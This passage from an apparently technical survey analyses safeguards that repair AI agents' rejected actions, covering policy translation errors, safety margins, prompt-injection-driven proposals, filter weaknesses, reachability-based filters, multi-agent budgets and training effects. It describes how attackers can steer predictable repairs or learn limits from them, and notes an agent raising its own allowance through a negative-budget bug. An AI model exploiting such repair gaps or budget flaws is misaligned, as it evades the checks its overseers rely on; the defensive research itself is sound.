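Later results vary with the task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that translations into PDDL often passed every automatic check, including a review by the same language model that had written them, but matched the correct version less consistently. This was true for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. By contrast, every model tested in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) translated more than 92% of video-game testers' goals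 correctly. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an agent translated statements into Lean, the language that LEANGUARD uses for its policies. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% kept the meaning. Newer models seem to do better. A language-model judge rejected 54 translations by two of them, but a review found real translation errors in only 4.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) ran the test closest to a safeguard's rules. They translated 714 sentences about who may do what with which data; 95.7% of the results were faithful to their sentence, and the other 31 had errors. That is far better than the survey's figure, but a safeguard with hundreds of rules could still contain several wrong ones, and repair would steer rejected proposals toward any nearby gap in them.

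Checking that rules are well formed catches few of these errors. In *ActPlane* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent turned all 607 policies in a collection into rules that compiled, 605 of them on the first attempt, but a rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. In an example from Habib and colleagues, a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the rule opens the patient's whole record. When they planted such errors in correct policies for an earlier system, its five structural tests caught only 9.2% of them.

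A better check is to translate each rule back into English and compare it with its source. Habib and colleagues had a language model make the comparison, and it found 26 of the 31 errors. People had to review 10.5% of the sentences, or about 75, and roughly two thirds of those reviews found no error. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the model that writes the English description is not shown the original sentence and so cannot repeat its wording.

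Back-translation cannot find a missing rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore also numbers every requirement in the policy and links each formal rule to one of them, which exposes any requirement that has no rule. Such gaps occur in practice. The compiler in *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, extracted candidate rules from only 6 of 8 sections of an airline policy and 8 of 12 sections of a retail policy. Rules about tool calls also don't cover what the agent writes to the user, and the remaining attacks on LEANGUARD did their harm through those messages.

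Some requirements cannot be expressed in the formal language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where what counts as sensitive depends on the context. The policy language that Habib and colleagues export to cannot express even simple conditions, so a permission that should hold only until registration closes becomes permanent, with the condition kept only as a comment. They also tried a strict export that leaves out conditional permissions, which prevents this error but denies the action even when the condition holds.

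Since no check finds every gap, a designer can also restrict the repair by capping the drift. With a cap of 100 units, the safeguard with the mistaken limit of 4,000 would still reduce a payment of 4,050 to 4,000, but it would block a payment of 10,000. The designer can also allow repairs only to fields that the rules cover thoroughly, which would have stopped the clinic's table. Both restrictions prevent some good repairs, and neither helps with a harmful proposal that the rules already permit.

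### No room for error

When actions can vary continuously, the nearest permitted action to a rejected proposal always lies on the edge of the permitted set, so a minimal repair leaves no margin for error. If the action had room on every side, the safeguard could move it slightly closer to the proposal and it would still be permitted.

Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres behind the vehicle in front. The car's sensor is right on average, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The car proposes to close the gap to 3 metres, and the safeguard changes the target to a measured gap of exactly 5 metres. The true gap is 5 metres minus the sensor's error. The error is as likely to be positive as negative, so the car is too close half the time, even though the safeguard computed the repair correctly.

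If the safeguard aims for 5 + *m* metres, the car is too close only when the sensor reading is more than *m* metres too high. The probability of this is Φ(−*m*/0.5), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

| Gap the safeguard aims for | Chance that the true gap is under 5 metres |
| --- | --- |
| 5 metres | 50% |
| 5.5 metres | 16% |
| 6 metres | 2.3% |
| 6.5 metres | 0.13% |
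| 7 metres | 0.003% |

An extra metre, which is two standard deviations, cuts the risk from a half to about 2%. If the car had proposed a gap of 8 metres, the safeguard would not have changed it, and the chance of being too close would have been about one in a billion. Repair therefore moves proposals that were already too risky to the limit, where a small error matters most. Blocking avoids this if the car has a safe fallback, such as keeping its current distance, though a blocking safeguard would also accept a proposal of exactly 5 metres.

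The margin takes up space. In a queue of cars 4.5 metres long, increasing the gap from 5 to 6 metres reduces the number of cars per kilometre from about 105 to 95. In tight places, a margin can also leave no admissible action, so the machine has to use its fallback more often. A better sensor allows a smaller margin. If the standard deviation were 0.25 metres, a margin of half a metre would give the same 2.3%.

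If a designer adds the margin only to repairs to save space, the safeguard accepts any measured gap of 5 metres or more but moves rejected proposals to 6. This brings back the jumps described earlier, because a proposal of 5 metres stays at 5 and a proposal of 4.99 becomes 6. It also lets through proposals between 5 and 6 metres, which carry a risk of up to 50%. Requiring a measured gap of at least 6 metres for every proposal avoids both problems, but the safeguard will then change some safe proposals, such as one with a measured gap of 5.5 metres and a true gap of 5.4.

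The percentages also depend on assumptions about the sensor. If the sensor overstates every gap by half a metre on average, a one-metre margin leaves a risk of 16% instead of 2.3%. Real sensors can also make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. No realistic margin helps if the sensor misses the other vehicle entirely.

Tool calls have limits of this kind too. Suppose an agent has 40 units left in its budget and the safeguard reduces a foreign payment to exactly 40. If the exchange rate moves 1% against the agent before the bank settles the payment, the bank charges the account 40.4 and the agent overspends. In this case, holding back one unit would be enough to prevent that.

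### Losing the purpose of the action

An action can satisfy correct rules by a wide margin and still be useless, or worse than doing nothing. Suppose an agent in a hospital orders 500 milligrams of an antibiotic and a rule caps the dose at 250. The reduced dose may be too weak to clear the infection, while still exposing the patient to side effects. The patient's chart will also show that treatment has begun, so a doctor may not look for an alternative. Similarly, if an agent tries to pay a supplier whose account is not on the approved list, the closest approved account belongs to someone else. LEANGUARD's search, which redirected refunds to the original payment method, would have had the same problem with the customer who refused that method.

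The harm can be greater when a proposal has several steps that depend on each other. Suppose an agent proposes to copy a folder to an outside server and then delete the original. The policy forbids copying files to outside servers but allows the agent to delete files. A safeguard that measures closeness by edit distance can repair the proposal with a single change, dropping the copy and keeping the deletion. The files are then lost, even though every step the agent ran was permitted.

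Database researchers encountered a version of this problem two decades ago. A database can stop users from seeing data they have no right to see by rewriting their queries. *Access Control by Query Modification* (Byun, 2004) traces this idea to a 1974 proposal by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong. If Smith may see only Smith's own record and asks for Jones's salary, the database adds Smith's restriction to the query, searches for an employee whose name is both Jones and Smith, and finds nobody.

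An empty result at least looks odd, but Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, were concerned with answers that look normal. In *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues give the example of a student, Alice, who may see only her own grades and asks for the highest grade in her databases course. The system silently changes the query and returns Alice's own highest grade, so she may conclude that she is the best in the class. Similarly, Byun notes that a student who asks for the average grade will receive the average of only their own grades.

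Let *D* be the whole database, *D*ᵤ the part the user may see and *Q* the user's query. The system instead runs a rewritten query, *Q*ₛ, chosen so that *Q*ₛ(*D*) = *Q*(*D*ᵤ). The rewritten query reveals nothing forbidden, and its answer is correct for *D*ᵤ. But the user asked about *D* and cannot tell that the answer covers only *D*ᵤ.

Rizvi and colleagues call this the Truman model and propose a Non-Truman model in its place. The system checks whether the permitted data is enough to answer the query as written. If so, it runs the query unchanged. Otherwise, it rejects the query and tells the user. Alice can still get her own average by asking for it, but the system refuses to answer her question about the highest grade in the class, so she isn't misled.

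The drawback is that the system has to decide which queries the permitted data can answer, and Kanza and colleagues point out that for some kinds of query no algorithm can always decide this. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) nevertheless built a practical system, *Blockaid*, on the same principle and tested it on three existing web applications. Blockaid sends permitted queries to the database unchanged and blocks the rest. The median page took 2% to 12% longer to load when the system could reuse earlier decisions. Developers also had to change applications that fetched data before checking whether the user could see it. Blockaid can in principle reject a harmless query, but it never did in the tests.

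When a safeguard changes a language-model agent's query without telling the agent, the result can lead the agent to take a harmful action. Suppose an agent tries to check all of a company's invoices for duplicates before paying a bill, and the safeguard narrows the search to the one department whose records the agent may read. The search finds no duplicate, so the agent pays a bill that another department has already paid. If the safeguard had refused the search, the agent would have known that the check had not been done.

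The databases mislead users by changing their queries without notice. If Alice's answer came with a note that it covered only her own grades, she would not misread it. A safeguard that repairs an agent's action can likewise report both the proposed action and the one it ran, so that the agent does not continue as if the original had succeeded. Such reports are easy to add, although they may reveal that restricted data exists. They also come too late for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a folder.

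For those actions, the designer has to state in advance which changes preserve the purpose, as Sankar and colleagues do with their intent condition. The hospital could allow an agent to move a dose to a later hour but never to change its size. The designer has to write such conditions for every tool, and a cautious designer will rule out many acceptable repairs.

Substitution does not always damage the task. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C's task success improved because it produces a permitted alternative instead of only blocking. But Agent-C's language model uses the whole conversation to write that alternative, which a safeguard that minimises distance between actions cannot do. The gains are therefore only indirect evidence for minimal repair.

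### Hostile input

The proposed action may reflect the wishes of someone other than the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent that answers questions from a database, and assumes that an attacker can control the question and perhaps the contents of the database, either of which can influence what the agent proposes.

An exact repair does not add to the set of actions that can run, so it gives no new options to an attacker who fully controls the proposal and can already request any admissible action. It can help an attacker who controls only part of the proposal. Suppose an outsider can influence the amount on an invoice but not the other payment details. A safeguard that blocks would refuse an inadmissible amount, but one that repairs may change the payment date or the payee instead. Anyone who knows the rules and the distance measure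 can predict that change, which makes repairs easy to audit but also helps an attacker exploit them.

A repair also reveals more than a refusal. If it cuts a proposed payment from 1,000 units to 40, the recipient learns the exact limit.

The risk is greater when the repair is not exact. MITRE's *CWE-182*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that filter data in a way that collapses it into an unsafe value. For example, when a filter deletes a forbidden sequence of characters from a text, the characters on either side come together and may form a forbidden sequence themselves. The filter has then made a harmless input dangerous. MITRE lists bypassing the program's protection as the typical consequence. OpenSSF's *CWE-182*, a guide for programmers, adds that converting text from one character encoding to another can have the same effect.

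An exact projection cannot fail in this way, because its output is permitted by definition and repairing it again would change nothing. A filter that deletes forbidden pieces lacks both properties, as do several of the approximate methods described earlier, including *MORTAR*.

The standard defence is to check the action again after the repair, in the exact form that will run. MITRE recommends that programs decode input and convert it to a single standard form before validating it. Decoding it again after validation can reintroduce a danger that the check had ruled out. *Trident* (2026), a security design for agents, applies a similar principle when the user asks to amend the permissions for a pending tool call. Once the user confirms the amendment, the monitor checks the call again as if it were new. The monitor denies the call if it is still unauthorised, if the amendment fails, or if the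 user never confirms the amendment.

Checking the action again after repair usually adds little delay, since the safeguard already has a checker. But this second check shows only that the repaired action satisfies the rules. It can't detect whether an attacker steered the repair toward that action, and it misses any harm the rules don't cover.

The other standard defence is to reject the input. MITRE advises programs to list what they accept instead of listing everything dangerous, and to either reject any input that doesn't strictly conform or transform it into something that does. This allows repair, provided the result meets the full specification. For agents, a reasonable compromise is to repair a proposal only when all its values come from trusted sources, such as the user's request or the company's own records, and to block it otherwise. An agent that works mainly from strangers' emails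 would then have few of its proposals repaired.

Blocking has a different problem, because anyone who can make a proposal inadmissible can stop the agent's work. Asking the user to approve each step would avoid both problems, but *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* calls this impractical for a database agent because the number of requests grows with each question, round of the agent's work and database access.

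## What repeated repairs do over time

A safeguard usually checks one action at a time, but each action changes the situation in which it checks the next. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The AI proposes to keep the same speed, and the safeguard requires only that the car not hit the wall within the next second. After that second the car will be 10 metres from the wall, so the safeguard allows the proposal, even though the car will then be too close to stop in time.

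From then on, the car cannot stop before the wall. Even under full braking it would cover 16 metres in the following second, so the safeguard has no permitted action to substitute. If the safeguard brakes fully anyway, the car hits the wall at about 15 metres per second. The checker applied its rule correctly both times, but the rule covered only the next second.

### Staying inside the safe set

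The safe set contains every state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. A car *d* metres from the wall and moving towards it at *v* metres per second is in this set if *d* ≥ *v*²/16. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the car has 5 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second.

Engineers describe this spare room with a *reachability value*. Let ℓ(*s*) be the safety margin in situation *s*, here the distance to the wall. The value is

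*V*(*s*) = max over all policies of (min over all future times *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ))

It is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the car, *V* = *d* − *v*²/16, and the safe set consists of the situations where *V* is zero or more. To check an action, the safeguard computes the value of the situation that follows it:

| Action in the first second | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Value (m) |
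| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No braking | 20 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 16 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| Braking at 5.7 m/s² | 14.3 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Full braking, 8 m/s² | 12 | 14 | 9 | 5 |

Minimal repair would therefore brake at 5.7, the smallest change that keeps the car in the safe set. The car would then have to brake fully all the way to the wall.

Few machines have a formula for *V* as simple as this one. In general, a computer can compute *V* backwards with the equation *V*(*s*) = min(ℓ(*s*), max over *a* of *V*(*s*′)), where *s*′ is the situation after action *a*. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine. With 100 grid points per quantity, the car needs 10,000 points, and an arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds needs 10²⁸. This is why Tabbara and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, whose robot filters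 appeared earlier, trained neural networks to estimate the value.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a *predictive safety filter*, which looks for one safe plan from the present situation instead of computing the whole safe set. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of *N* actions that respects every limit and ends in a small set of situations already known to be safe, such as standing still in front of the wall. Among these plans, it picks one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal. It runs only that action and then plans again. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one. So a system that starts with a safe plan always has one, provided the model of its motion is correct.

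*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that many robots can reach a known safe situation just by slowing down. For the car, the check becomes "take the proposed action for one second, then brake", which would have caught the mistake at 30 metres.

Looking only a short way ahead makes this filter too cautious but not unsafe, so it does less damage here than in the one-second check. If the plan may last only two seconds and must end at a standstill, the filter never lets the car exceed 16 metres per second, because the car could not stop in time from a higher speed.

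A wrong model is more dangerous. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 33 metres to stop, so it can no longer stop in time with 30 metres left. Wabersich and Zeilinger handle uncertainty by tightening the limits along the plan so that the true path stays within the original limits with a chosen probability. That requires a good estimate of how wrong the model can be.

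### A recovery policy for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied reachability values to language-model agents. They argue that an agent's safety depends on where a sequence of actions leads, and that refusing to act can be dangerous. Their safeguard, ReGuard, therefore measures failure by outcomes. The margin ℓ is the budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent, and the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a driving agent.

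ReGuard estimates a number *Q*(*z*, *a*), the smallest margin that will follow if the agent takes action *a* now and then acts as safely as possible. Here *z* is the agent's text-based picture of the situation. The rule is

run *a* if *Q*(*z*, *a*) > 0; otherwise run the action with the highest *Q*

Unlike minimal repair, ReGuard chooses a substitute without using the rejected proposal. In the braking example, its rule would brake at 8 instead of 5.7 and keep all 5 metres of spare room. That leaves more margin for error but discards any useful information in the proposal about the task. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, the same approach made the arm less successful at stacking blocks.

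*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a compromise between the two, a filter that changes the proposal only slightly but requires the new action to keep at least a fraction β of the safety value that the best recovery action would keep. With β = 0.5, the car would have to keep 2.5 of its 5 metres and would brake at 6.8.

Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to estimate *Q*, using trial and error in a simulator. In the driving test, the model reads a description of the car's position, its heading and the distances to two round obstacles, and then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moves at a constant speed. The table gives the results when each policy drove on its own:

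| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same training method, with the true state of the world | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted, taught by the policy in the first row | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, taught by a language-model judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The short-sighted policies learned from a score for each single action. Pandya and colleagues call the version scored by a language-model judge the realistic one, because a designer would not normally have perfect labels. ReGuard beat that version by a large margin, 33 points. But the short-sighted policy trained with perfect labels did better than ReGuard, so scoring single actions is not a problem when the scores reflect where each action leads. The judge's scores apparently did not reflect this.

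Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard's driving policy to reach the goal as well as avoid crashes, so it could complete the drive by itself. The 77.3% is therefore also not the success rate of a safeguard monitoring another driver.

A separate test used ReGuard as a safeguard, with three Llama models as drivers. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every driver, but a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, had the lowest failure rate. It was retrained to predict whether the next step would cause a failure, and the run ended when it predicted one.

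That low failure rate is misleading. The simulated car cannot brake, so the guard ends the run instead. A run that ends early counts as neither a success nor a failure, so a guard that ended every run at the first step would have a failure rate of zero. The success rate was no higher with the stop-only guard than with no guard.

Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, even when that policy had reached the goal 81.9% of the time on its own. The classifier looked only one step ahead, so it often flagged danger too late for recovery, like the one-second check on the braking car. The check and the recovery policy have to suit each other, and ReGuard trains them together. ReGuard was still overconfident, recognising as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

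In the shopping test, the agent had to get a cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o both succeeded in seven of eight cases, while three Llama models without extra training each succeeded in four or five. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B removed small items first and ran out of removals with expensive items still in the cart. With only eight carts, the tie shows little more than that a capable general model can sometimes plan ahead without special training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do at least as well.

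Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard advise a simulated human driver, stepping in only when it predicted danger. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the experiment tested its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to choose the right action.

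ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, which exists for a car among obstacles but not for most office work. It also learns one fixed definition of failure and must be retrained if that definition changes.

### Getting stuck

A system can stay safe forever without finishing its task. The robot described earlier stalled in front of a pillar, but a small sideways push would free it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that some stuck points are worse because the robot returns to them after such a push.

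In their example, the target is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1.5 metres is centred 3 metres north of it. The task puts six times as much weight on east–west error as on north–south error. Suppose a robot with a plain safety filter proposes the velocity (−6*x*, −*y*) when it is at (*x*, *y*). At the northern edge of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), it proposes (0, −4.5), which points straight into the obstacle. The nearest permitted velocity is zero, so the robot stops.

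If the robot is pushed 0.1 metres to the right along the edge, the task pulls it back sideways at 0.6 metres per second. The edge slopes slightly downward there, so the southward part of the proposal slides the robot away from the top, but only at about 0.3 metres per second, and the robot goes back and stops again. If the task weighted both directions equally, the pull back would be only 0.1 metres per second, and the robot would slide off and go round the obstacle. Reis and colleagues simulated a closely related controller, which handles the task and the safety rule in one quadratic program. In their simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), never reached the target.

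A filtered system gets stuck at a point on the edge of the safe region if the task pushes it straight into the forbidden side there, so that the smallest correction cancels the motion entirely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* proves that these are the only new resting points such a filter can create, and that changing how early the filter starts to slow the machine doesn't remove them. Changing the measure of distance can move them, because it determines which correction is smallest. For systems with two state variables and a forbidden region of limited size, the number of stuck points is odd, so there is always at least one, and at best all of them are unstable.

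According to *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026), adding a filter to a controller that always reaches its target can also make the machine circle forever or run off without limit from some starting points, even while it still reaches the target from others. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) studies the same problems when several rules apply at once.

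Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Reis and colleagues rotate the task's preferred directions as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull of the task never lines up with the push of the safety rule. They prove that this leaves no stuck points on the edge if the robot can move in every direction. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) gives another modified program for a broader class of machines.
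- *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) adjusts the task controller with the filter in place. Before training, the controller had a stable stuck point on a round obstacle. Afterwards every simulated path reached the target, and the remaining stuck point seemed to be unstable.
- Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, judge the whole path the robot would follow without correction. Their filter leaves alone a path that passes close to an obstacle but misses it, and steers the robot off a path that leads into one.

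Vats and colleagues report that their method avoids the head-on trap entirely. It works because the motion policy is fixed and known to converge, so a computer can follow the path to its end. An AI that changes its plan along the way does not meet that assumption. On an exactly central path, passing left or right is equally good, so the filter presumably still needs a way to break the tie.

Agents that use tools can get stuck too. Suppose an agent has to put a report in a public folder, but the safeguard redirects the file to a private one. The agent looks in the public folder, finds nothing and tries again, and the safeguard makes the same permitted repair each time. Telling the agent about the repair should usually end the loop, and a limit on repeated repairs would end it even if that failed.

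### Rapid switching at the boundary

If the filter pushes a machine back from a limit instead of holding it there, the controller soon drives it toward the limit again, and the machine oscillates, which engineers call *chattering*. This can occur even when the admissible set is convex, because the situation changes at every step.

Safety filters usually minimise only the change to the next action. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) argue that this lets the machine come very close to the limit before the filter makes a large correction. They instead minimise the weighted sum of squared corrections over the next *M* steps, and simulate the controller to predict which actions it will propose.

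The braking car shows why this helps. Minimal repair in continuous time waits a quarter of a second and then brakes at 8 for 2.5 seconds. Braking at 6.7 from the start stops the car at the wall in 3 seconds. If the AI never proposes braking, the squared correction, summed over time, is 160 for the first method and 133 for the second, so the filter has to step in earlier to change less overall.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested both versions on a small drone. Its controller tried to swing 1.5 metres to either side, but the rule allowed only 0.75. The averages over five flights were:

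| | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillation near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Steps with a noticeable correction, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |
| Largest correction | 46 cm | 30 cm |
| Overall size of the corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |

The longer view produced more than twice as many corrections, but smaller ones. A designer who counted interventions would have chosen the worse filter.

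Chattering can also become a safety problem. The safety guarantee depends on a model's predictions of how the machine will move. Engineers usually fit that model to ordinary movements, so its predictions may be wrong during rapid reversals.

Looking ten steps ahead took about 60% more computing time in simulation. It also requires a controller that the filter can simulate, which rules out a human operator. Another method needs less computation and penalises every rapid change of action, but it also alters harmless movements. On the drone, this method made 299 corrections and reduced the jerkiness of the commands by about half, while the ten-step filter reduced it by 80%.

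### Small changes that add up

Suppose a robot walks along the inside of a round fence of radius 50 metres at 1 metre per second, and always proposes to keep going in its current direction. Every second, the filter turns it by just over one degree to keep it inside, which changes its velocity by only 0.02 metres per second. After 157 seconds the robot has walked halfway round the fence and is heading the opposite way, 186 metres from where its original course would have taken it.

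The drift stays small because the safeguard measures each repair against the latest proposal, which earlier repairs have already shaped. Similarly, if a fare limit moves a trip-planning agent's flight to the next morning, the agent may move the hotel booking and the meeting to match. Those later changes count as zero drift because the agent proposed them itself.

A safeguard could compare the current situation with the AI's plan from before the first repair. For a long task, this requires storing the plan and deciding which later departures from it are sensible, since the AI may have changed its plan for good reasons. A simpler precaution is to show the user the original plan again after several repairs.

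Minimising each change can also directly reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a filter does not account for the long-term return on the task. Given two routes round an obstacle, it takes the one that begins with the smaller correction, even if that route is much longer.

### When no permitted action is left

The braking car at 10 metres had no admissible action because an earlier mistake had taken it outside the safe set. The same can happen to a system with a perfect checker if someone pushes it or the road turns out to be icy. Minimal repair then has no admissible action to substitute, but the choice of action still matters. Without braking, the car hits the wall at 20 metres per second, and full braking reduces the energy of the impact by 40%.

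A predictive filter still has its last plan, but that plan may no longer be safe if the surprise was large. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a second planning problem with limits softened so that it always has a solution. Its plans gradually return the system to situations where the original filter works. The car cannot recover this way before it crashes.

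Zhang and colleagues tested *FAITH* in such cases, where it steers toward the least harmful action. In a simple braking problem, 350 of the 4,096 starting situations had no safe future. *FAITH* braked as hard as possible from the start, and no method did less harm on average. In the humanoid test described earlier, some pushes were so strong that the robot entered the protected area under every method. In those runs, *FAITH* reduced the average intrusion depth by about 40% compared with no filter, and by 7% compared with the best conventional barrier filter. Depth is only a rough measure of harm, because the study did not model impact forces or injuries to people.

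### Several agents and one limit

Suppose a team has spent 60 units of a shared budget of 100. Two agents each see 40 units left, and each proposes to spend 70 at the same moment. Each agent has its own safeguard, which correctly cuts the payment to 40. Both payments go through, and the team overspends by 40.

Each safeguard found the nearest permitted payment for its own agent. The safeguards enforced *x* ≤ 40 and *y* ≤ 40 separately, but the limit applies to the total of the two payments, *x* + *y* ≤ 40.

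Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, observed something similar with a team of three language-model agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see a live count. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, no run exceeded the limit, and the team made no less progress on average. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The software blocked the command instead of repairing it because a single command has no smaller version.

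*Joint repair* looks for the nearest pair of payments that satisfies the shared rule. For two proposals of 70, straight-line distance gives 20 each. If one agent asks for 70 and the other for 10, the outcome depends much more on the method:

| Method | First agent (asks for 70) | Second agent (asks for 10) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate repairs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| One at a time, first agent first | 40 | 0 | 40 |
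| One at a time, second agent first | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A fixed half for each | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Joint repair, straight-line distance | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Joint repair, proportional cuts | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Only repairing each agent's request separately breaks the limit. Giving each agent a fixed half of the limit leaves 10 units unused, and it would cut a payment of 30 to 20 even if the other agent wanted nothing. Repairing both requests together by straight-line distance reduces the smaller request to zero.

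Joint repair also rewards exaggeration. If both agents ask for 70, each gets 20. If one raises its request to 90, the nearest permitted pair gives it 30 and the other agent 10. An agent or developer that learns this has a reason to ask for more than the agent needs. Proportional cuts have the same problem. A designer can reduce this weakness by giving each agent a weight that doesn't depend on its request.

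Robotics researchers use such weights to decide which agents should give way. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026), a higher weight penalizes changes to an agent's action more heavily, so the joint repair shifts more of the change to the other agents. This joint repair needs every agent's proposal at the same time. The number of pairs that might collide also grows quickly with the number of agents, so some methods limit the calculation to the pair in most danger.

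The agents can avoid exchanging proposals if someone divides each shared rule among them in advance. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) shows that if every robot can meet its own share, the robots can satisfy the rule together. Each robot can check whether it can meet its share using only its own limits. Equal shares are the usual choice but may be impossible. Suppose a car and a lorry approaching each other must reduce their closing speed by 8 metres per second within a second. The car can slow by 6 and the lorry by 3. Equal shares of 4 fail because the lorry can't slow by that much, but 5 for the car and 3 for the lorry works. The paper's method therefore sets the shares by optimisation.

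For money and computing resources, the standard solution is to reserve the amount an action needs before it starts. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, distinguishes this from only checking that enough is left. In the example with two agents, the first agent would reserve all 40 units, leaving none for the second.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this on agents that share a budget for language-model calls. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they used a common counter without locking it, and in none when the counter was properly locked.

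The drawback is that reserved money sits idle. Nobody knows the exact cost of a language-model call in advance, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the eventual amount. At four times, a call that ends up costing 10 units would hold all 40 remaining units until it finished, and a second agent would have to wait even though 30 units would then be released. Counting the tokens exactly before each call almost eliminated the excess but added one to two seconds. A payment of a known amount doesn't have this problem.

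An agent can also divide its budget when it hands over part of its work. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, subtracts the amount given to the second agent from the first agent's allowance, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative budget. The next version fixed this.

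## Training an AI whose actions are repaired

Many AIs that run behind a safeguard are still learning, and repairing their actions changes what they learn from. Suppose a payments agent learns by trial and error while a safeguard cuts every payment above 40 units to 40. Proposals of 41 and 400 lead to the same payment and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to propose less. Markgraf and colleagues use the term *action aliasing* for many different rejected proposals having the same repair.

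### Where the repair sits

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* chooses an action in each situation, and a reward scores the result. Training seeks the policy with the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards usually count for less. Many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return that will follow an action. They compute which small change to the action would raise the critic's prediction and adjust the policy in that direction. Other algorithms draw actions at random and raise the probability of those that did better than expected.

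A designer can treat the repair as part of the environment. The learner proposes an action *d*, the safeguard runs the repaired action *G*(*d*), and the learner, which does not observe the repair, credits the reward to *d*. Alternatively, the designer can make the repair the last step of the policy. The critic then scores *G*(*d*), and the training algorithm differentiates through the repair to find how to change *d*.

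Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs if the admissible set is convex. The designs differ in whether they treat the repair as part of the learner or part of the environment, but the same proposals lead to the same executed actions and rewards in both.

The two designs make identical updates at every step if the policy draws its actions at random and the critic scores only situations, as in the algorithm A2C. The choice between them matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy gives one action per situation and whose critic scores actions.

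### Why the learning signal disappears

Suppose the best payment is 30 units and a payment of *a* earns a reward of −(*a* − 30)². Without a safeguard, a proposal of 400 would earn −136,900 and a slightly smaller one would earn more, so training would push the proposal down. The repair reduces every proposal above 40 to 40, which earns −100. A critic that has learned this correctly assigns the same value to all proposals above 40, so it gives the agent no gradient toward smaller ones. The agent keeps proposing 400 and paying 40, and training never moves it toward 30.

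Random exploration helps only when the agent's proposals are centred near the limit. If they are normally distributed around 41 with a standard deviation of 10, about 46% fall below the limit of 40, and the agent can discover that smaller payments earn more. With the same standard deviation but a mean of 400, practically none fall below 40.

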